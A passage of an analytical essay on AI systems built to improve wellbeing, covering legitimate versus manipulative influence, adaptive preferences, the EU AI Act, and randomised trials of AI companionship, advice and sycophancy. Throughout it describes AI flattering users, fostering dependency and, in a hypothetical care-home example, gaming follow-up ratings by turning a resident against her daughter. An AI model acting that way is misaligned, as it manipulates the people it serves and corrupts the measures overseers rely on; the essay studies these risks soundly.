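| It doesn't cause a mistake | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids | Allows |
| It isn't hidden | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| The person approves beforehand | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids |
| The person approves afterwards | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
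| The person wouldn't resist on seeing how it happened | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids | Allows |
| The person would accept it with full information | Allows | Allows | Unclear | Unclear | Forbids | Allows |

The criterion of approval afterwards, which is roughly what chatbot ratings record, allows everything, including the cult. The criteria disagree most about flattery, which three allow and four forbid. Any rule that protects only a person's freedom to choose and to leave will allow flattery.

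Two criteria, the one that forbids causing mistakes and Christman's test of whether the person would resist, match most people's likely judgments in every column. But both are hard to apply while an AI is running, because the first requires knowing what is true or appropriate, and the second requires knowing how someone would react to something she hasn't seen. Checking whether an AI discloses what it is doing and lets people stop is much easier. A sensible compromise would be to require disclosure and an easy exit from the start, and to use the first two criteria when reviewing what the AI has done.

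### Content with too little

All of these criteria judge changes that an AI causes, so they do little to help someone like Sumner's beggar, whose standards were already low. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, starts with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge a situation only by whether people's wants are satisfied, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, because he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

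LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes how the economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea to argue against measuring wellbeing by happiness. Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still report being happy if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, including women's preferences about their own lives when they don't want things she considers central to a good human life.

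Suppose a care-home resident hasn't been outdoors for two years because nobody has had time to take her. She has stopped wanting to go, and she rates her weeks at 8 out of 10. If an AI assistant never mentions going outside, she remains safe, satisfied and uninfluenced by it, but she may be much worse off than she could be.

Christman's criterion might detect some adaptive preferences if the designer applied it to a person's whole history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that accepting one's values doesn't count if conditions prevent reflection altogether, as severe oppression may. The resident's case is less extreme, since she has had plenty of time to think.

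There is some evidence that deprivation shapes what people aim for. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether those who were able to stay in full-time education at sixteen did so. But David Clark reviewed the evidence from poorer countries and found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to deprivation in this way.

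The philosopher Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for their flourishing, and that they would not have formed in better conditions. She warns that outsiders often see such preferences where there are none, because they may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind or overlook a reasonable trade-off. The resident might stay indoors because the garden step is dangerous, or to be with her best friend, who can't leave the building.

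These mistakes would be more serious if an AI made them, because permission to correct adaptive preferences could become permission to overrule anyone who is content. As a safeguard, Khader recommends discussing the suspected preference with the people who have it before trying to change anything. Nussbaum recommends giving people real opportunities and letting them decide whether to use them. An assistant following this advice would have the step repaired, offer to take the resident out on a warm day, and accept her answer.

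One refusal would not be strong evidence that she prefers to stay in. Robeyns notes that people with adaptive preferences may turn down an opportunity because they believe it isn't meant for them. The assistant should therefore ask more than once, although at some point repeated offers become nagging. Comparing an AI's influence with doing nothing works fairly well for limiting manipulation, but Kanwal and Tran admit that it is not enough when people's existing preferences involve harms such as addiction.

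### Keeping people as they are

Ammann's "value change problem" is the task of building AI that neither causes illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevents legitimate ones. Her main example of how an AI could prevent legitimate changes builds on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When people express a value as a number, they pay more attention to what the number measures and less to everything else. A student who concentrates on her grade average may neglect her curiosity. Normally she could correct this by noticing what the average leaves out, but concentrating on the average makes her less likely to notice.

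An AI that optimises for the number makes the problem worse. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and change her mind about what the job needs. A program that scores applications by the firm's existing criteria will reject the same candidate more reliably than she would, and the firm won't learn anything. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based only on a person's current interests would never have suggested jazz to Daniel.

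A happiness survey could have this effect too. If a resident rates her food, sleep and company every Sunday, and the assistant arranges her week around the ratings, she may come to think of a good week as one that scores well on those three things.

Ammann also worries that an AI may make people easier to predict. If a man orders a burger 60% of the time, an assistant that always predicts a burger is right 60% of the time. It could become more accurate by learning more about his tastes, or by steering him towards burgers until he orders one 95% of the time. One critic replied that most recommender systems are built only to get the next click and don't plan to make anyone predictable. Clickbait, for example, may make people less predictable later. Ammann agreed that the pressure to make people predictable comes partly from companies that profit from it, so it may not arise in a care home with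 different incentives.

A more basic objection is that people's deepest values should never change, and that what looks like a change in values is only a change in how someone pursues them. On this view, Daniel always valued beauty and has discovered that jazz provides it. If so, an AI should help people find out what serves their deepest values and leave those values alone. But people don't neatly separate their deepest values from the rest, and an AI that guessed wrong about which were deepest would protect the wrong ones. Ammann relies partly on Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should keep the freedom to change their minds.

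### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of influence since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
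3. This causes someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to her or to others, or such harm is reasonably likely.

Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, the rule applies even if nobody intended the harm, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether an AI has intentions. The preamble also exempts lawful medical treatment, including psychological therapy.

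In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open and lets people make an informed decision. One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission does not consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, so the prohibition on manipulative AI doesn't apply.

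The law therefore combines tests of how an influence works with a test of its result. This is reasonable when large fines are at stake, but it would be a poor rule for an AI whose goal is to make people happy. An assistant that secretly trained residents to love television, and left them healthy and delighted, might be lawful because a regulator could find no significant harm. Sunstein has proposed a broader legal right against manipulation. He thinks a rough definition is enough if it identifies the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate.

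### Measuring influence

Most existing tests of AI influence examine only what a model writes, sometimes in conversation with a simulated user. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that this isn't enough, because the effect also depends on who the person is, how long they talk to the AI and in what setting. She prefers randomised trials with real people, and her team has run three large ones.

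| Subject of the trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting secrets out of people in games of deception | 16,000 | AI systems were better at it than humans, although players had an incentive not to tell an AI anything |
| Persuasion | 77,000 | The most advanced models produced an increase of 12 to 16 percentage points |
| Relationships with AI over a month | 3,500 | People sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less |

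The persuasion trial measured how much models can influence people, not whether they do so legitimately. A model that moves opinion by 12 points with accurate evidence gets the same score as one that moves it just as far with invented evidence. The trial also found that extra training could make small, openly available models as persuasive as the most advanced ones, so rules that cover only the largest models would leave out some of the most persuasive ones.

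The relationship trial comes closer to detecting illegitimate influence. The researchers adjusted the models internally to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship, and assigned people to different versions. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at first but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Wanting something more while liking it less is a sign that people are losing control of a habit, which counts against the AI on Ammann's criterion. People became most attached to models that were only moderately inclined to seek a relationship, so a test that compared only the most and least inclined versions could miss the strongest effect.

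A trial could also test legitimacy more directly by telling people how the AI had influenced them and then asking for their views again. Suppose an AI shifts people's views by 12 points, and the shift shrinks to 4 points once they learn how it chose its arguments. Two-thirds of the change depended on people not knowing this, which is evidence that the influence fails Christman's test. The trial could mislead in both directions. Some people go on believing a falsehood after learning where it came from, while others might reject a sound argument only because an AI had picked it to persuade them.

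## Testing a wellbeing target on real users

A designer can use definitions of happiness, safety and influence to set an AI's goal, but can only find out whether the AI meets that goal by testing it on people. The test has to compare how people fare with the AI to how they would have fared without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

Comparing heavy users with light users is a poor way to test a wellbeing target. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year. People who kept using AI for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with other people. But *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used Ash, a mental health chatbot, on more days were functioning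 better after four weeks.

One product may harm people while the other helps them. The results could also arise because lonely people seek out companion apps and people who are already recovering find it easier to keep using a mental health app. The Ash result is small, with use of the app explaining at most about 2% of the variation in functioning, and three of the study's four researchers work for the company behind the app.

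### What each part of a trial catches

An AI can raise a wellbeing score in several ways without improving anyone's life. Each part of a well-run trial blocks some of them.

| Part of the trial | False gain it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Happier or more motivated people choose to use the AI | Anything the AI does to people's answers |
| A control group that gets attention but not the AI's advice | People feel better because they are in a study or have someone to talk to | Effects that both kinds of conversation share |
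| Follow-up weeks later | The AI lifts people's mood just before the question | Lasting changes in beliefs or standards |
| Tracing everyone who started | Unhappy people drop out | People who stay but don't answer frankly |
| Measures kept out of training | The AI has learned to raise one particular score | Tactics that raise every questionnaire score |
| Outcomes other than self-report | Gratitude, flattery or a shifted answer scale | Events that the AI can arrange or record itself |

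In the care home, a researcher could randomly give half the residents the assistant and the other half a chatbot that talks about gardening and gives no advice about their lives. Two months later, someone unconnected with the assistant would visit on a random day and ask both groups how satisfied they are. She would also check the visitors' book and who still goes outdoors, two measures the assistant's developers never used in training.

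Dropout can distort a survey's average wellbeing score. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey completed the second. If those 439 rated their lives at 7 on average and the other 743 would have averaged 5, the second survey's average would be 7, but the average for all 1,182 would be about 5.7. The paper uses a statistical correction for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left.

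A trial also has to be large enough to detect the effect it is testing for. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold requires about 15.7/d² people in each group. A difference of 0.33 takes about 144 people per group, while a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300. On a 0–10 life satisfaction question with a standard deviation of 2, 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces the number needed, by roughly half if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

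For outcomes other than self-report, *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) suggests combining questionnaires with behavioural and administrative records. It also calls for safeguards so that a gain in one part of life, such as income, can't hide a serious loss in another, such as relationships. Records can mislead too, because a visitors' book also counts visits that a resident's daughter makes only because an assistant nagged her. Ruan and colleagues say their framework isn't ready to be used as an AI's reward function.

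### A month of talking to a friendly AI

The month-long study of AI relationships that Gausen described is the most thorough trial of this kind so far. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports it as two linked trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

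The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. These adjustments are harder to undo than a written instruction, so participants couldn't talk a cold version into being friendly. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, and to use an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations.

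| Measure | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, no clear difference | Little change |
| Feeling understood by it (0–100) | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, and faster for warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, and faster for warmer ones |
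| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference | Measured only at the start and end |

People therefore grew more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less. This needn't be a bad sign, since human friendships also become less exciting as attachment deepens. But friends usually come to understand each other better, and these participants felt less understood over the weeks. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at losing something pleasant.

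The estimate for emotional health is unusually precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit that the trial was too small to detect is probably very small. Warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this advantage also shrank. A developer who tested the AI only on the first day would have seen a more engaging product and happier users.

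Kirk and colleagues included one measure that didn't rely on what people said about their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did so, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left. But people also often said goodbye to the coldest version, so goodbye rates didn't clearly differ between the warm and cold versions overall. Goodbyes apparently reflect politeness or unfinished business as well as attachment, so a designer who relied on them alone would have misread the result.

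The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. About 23% came to like it less but find parting harder, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discuss their emotions with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one. Even slight changes counted, so these figures describe a tendency in a general population, not a diagnosis.

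The main weakness of the month-long trial is that everyone in it used an AI. It shows that warmth brought no benefit over coldness, but not how four weeks with either kind of AI compares with four weeks without one. The single-session group offers the closest comparison, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random. People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended up in about the same emotional health as that group, while those who discussed policy did slightly better. If the difference is real, talking to an AI about one's feelings may do less good than discussing policy with it.

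### Following the advice without feeling better

An AI could also raise wellbeing through what people do after the conversation, which matters more for an assistant that gives advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 British adults. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The eight advice groups differed in whether the AI had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it had personal information about the user.

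About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, about 75% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions during their conversations. People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about trivial ones, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe said they had acted on the advice.

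The researchers combined answers to about ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score and compared how much it had changed.

| Comparison | Difference right after the chat | Difference two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobby chat | −0.09 | −0.02, no clear difference |
| People who followed personal advice compared with those who didn't | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| People who followed hobby advice compared with those who didn't | +0.13 | +0.17 |

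Only the comparison in the top row is randomised, and it shows no lasting benefit. In the middle row, people who took the AI's advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the bottom row suggests that it would be misleading for a company to advertise this result. Following tips about a hobby was associated with at least as large an improvement, so people who act on advice may be more ready to change, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well.

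The control group also affects how we read the immediate result. Discussing a problem left people worse off than discussing a hobby, but the hobby chat had temporarily cheered people up. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. The hobby group is still the right comparison for someone deciding whether to build an advice-giving AI, because it separates the effect of the advice from the effect of having someone to talk to.

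The findings may not generalise far, because the trial tested one conversation with one model, and two or three weeks is a short time for career advice to help. The advice could have helped some people and harmed others, although depression and anxiety worsened at similar rates in every group. Luettgau and colleagues also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. They estimate that about 1% of participants would otherwise have received at least one.

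People whose personal information the AI could use followed its advice slightly more often than those who got impersonal advice (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Their wellbeing at follow-up was also slightly higher, but still no better than that of the hobby group.

### Personalisation, flattery and human company

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked more closely at personalisation in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and the third had no personal information. People felt closer to all three as the days passed, and personalisation made no clear difference. The trial therefore doesn't show that people grew closer to the AI because it had information about them.

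People reported confiding similar amounts whichever version they used. The transcripts differed slightly from these reports, because the number of personal details people shared rose faster with the version that remembered them. This result was exploratory, but it illustrates why a trial should record what people do as well as what they report.

After five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Those whose AI used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more like a person when it recalls earlier conversations than when it draws on a questionnaire. That wouldn't explain the fall among people whose AI remembered nothing. The trial had no group without AI, and the results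 don't include a general measure of wellbeing, so it's unknown whether people were worse off.

A longer trial found that an AI can affect how people feel about their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People who talked to the flattering AI felt better afterwards than those who talked to the neutral one, but at the end of the trial they rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

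The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so a count of visits or phone calls would not have shown the difference. The flattering AI seems to have changed the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points, and flattery cut this gap to 0.13. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The main comparisons are with the neutral AI group rather than the group without AI, so they show the effect of flattery, not the effect of using AI.

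### An app that seemed to help

The best evidence of a benefit comes from an app built to improve wellbeing. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish. Its chatbot, Sunnie, has short conversations with users and then suggests activities such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. The researchers assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

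By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than students on the waiting list. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. Their scores for flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, held steady while the waiting-list group's scores fell. The app made no clear difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

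These results are encouraging but fragile. The trial tested about a dozen outcomes, and most of the favourable ones had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, which none of the main trends would meet. That correction is harsh for outcomes that overlap this much, though, and the results mostly point the same way, which is reassuring.

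The waiting list is a bigger problem because students with the app knew they were getting something meant to make them happier, and every psychological outcome was self-reported. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general engagement or a wish to please the researchers could explain some of the effect. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another advises it and holds shares.

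Luettgau and colleagues' AI might also have looked better if they had compared it with a waiting list. But the difference between the products could matter too, because Flourish sends people off to do something, often with someone else, while the AIs in the other trials mainly kept talking. Comparing Flourish with an equally attentive chatbot about hobbies would help separate these explanations.

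### A mode for long-term wellbeing

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one mode of their language models that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to turn it on. They could also choose a role for the AI: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the AI disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or evidence, and the user could overrule it.

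A rating of a single answer can't capture the effect of getting that answer repeatedly. Suppose someone keeps asking an AI whether a person she likes is interested in her. She rates "They're probably just busy" highly each time because it is kind and may be true. Over several weeks, the same answer can keep her from facing the situation.

Anderson and colleagues describe three possible sources of training signal for wellbeing. The one needing the fewest resources would score each reply on whether it encourages habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as tolerating uncertainty or considering another person's view. A more demanding option is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity. Researchers would first use follow-up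 surveys sent days or weeks later to evaluate the AI and, once they had validated the surveys, to train it.

Two objections are that such an AI would be preachy and that it would impose its makers' idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that nobody has to use the mode, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. A third objection is that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive. They accept this, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and gets less scrutiny. A fourth is that better menus and warnings would be enough. They reply that a model trained for approval will keep undermining those measures.

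Making the mode optional protects people's freedom, but it may limit who benefits, because the people who most need a coach may prefer an AI that flatters them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

An optional mode is also harder to test, since people who choose it will differ from those who don't. A company could avoid this problem by offering the mode to a random half of its users and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If 20% of those offered the mode accept it, and the whole group offered it ends up 0.02 standard deviations better off, then the mode improved the wellbeing of those who accepted by about 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations, provided the offer had no effect on those who declined. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 39,000 people per group, which is impractical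 for most universities but easy for a company with millions of users.

### When the follow-up becomes the target

Once a company trains an AI on follow-up surveys, the AI is rewarded for influencing the answers. Waiting a month before the survey removes the reward only for tricks that wear off by then. Suppose the care-home assistant can respond in one of three ways to the resident who has quarrelled with her daughter.

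| Action | Change in her rating that evening | Change a month later | Daughter's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play old songs | +2 | 0 | None |
| Help her make up with her daughter | −0.5 | +1 | Weekly |
| Convince her that her daughter isn't worth missing | +0.5 | +1.5 | None |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. An assistant trained on the evening rating plays songs, while one trained on the monthly rating turns the resident against her daughter. A measure of regret would have the same fault, because someone who has come to believe she was right all along feels no regret.

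Social media companies have already tried targeting longer-term outcomes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back. People also come back to things they depend on. The warm AIs in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would have looked like a success if judged by future demand, because people wanted more AI companionship even though they were no healthier for it.

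Delay also weakens the training signal. Someone who talks to an AI twice a day has about sixty conversations before a monthly survey, and her answer also reflects her job, her health and the weather. Denton and colleagues regard the difficulty of tracing outcomes to particular behaviour as a major obstacle. A model that predicts the survey result from each conversation would give quicker feedback, but the AI could then learn to raise the prediction without improving the actual result.

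A designer can reduce the problem by training on some measures and keeping others, such as the daughter's visits, for evaluation only. If the monthly rating rises while the visits stop, someone should investigate. But this protection weakens with repeated use. If developers try twenty versions and release the one that does best on the reserved measures, they are optimizing for those measures too, though more slowly than through training.

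Testing the winning version again on new people shows whether it scored well by chance. It doesn't expose a version that scores well by influencing the measures, because the same influence will work on the new people. To detect that, the evaluators need some measures that weren't used to choose the winner, and they have to replace these measures from time to time.

### Wellbeing as a consideration within limits

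A developer can instead write rules that treat wellbeing as one consideration among several, rather than give the AI a wellbeing score to maximise. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes roughly this approach. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own.

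In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, faithfulness comes first and means understanding what people intend and value instead of following their instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. When the model helps someone compare job offers, it may take into account that she once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it. It may argue from a particular point of view if she asks, but not just because it guesses she would like to hear it.

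In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and accepts the kinds of reliance she would endorse on reflection. Anthropic also suggests a check for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

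In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says OpenAI's document sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI treated passages about loving humanity and being curious as matters of style and removed them. Under both documents, the model should check with a person who might not endorse her own request on reflection, so both rely on approval that the AI may already have shaped.

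The case for limits is that a ban on lying, unlike a penalty, holds no matter how much a comforting lie would add to a resident's predicted wellbeing. Limits also let the user decide what her life is for, so the company doesn't have to choose a theory of wellbeing for her.

But a limit only blocks what it covers, and people could disagree about whether a value such as "honesty and transparency" rules out presenting only the true facts that support one side.

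Those who favour training on outcomes can reply that a company still has to optimise its model to follow rules, and the model can learn to please whoever scores it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. A model could also follow every rule without improving people's lives. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the advice was almost entirely safe but left people's lives no better.

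The last point is a good argument for measuring wellbeing but a weaker one for training on it. A company could randomly assign users to a model trained to follow written rules or to one trained on follow-up surveys, then compare the two groups on outcomes that neither development team had used. If the users of the rule-following model did about as well, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk of rewarding an AI for how people say their lives are going.
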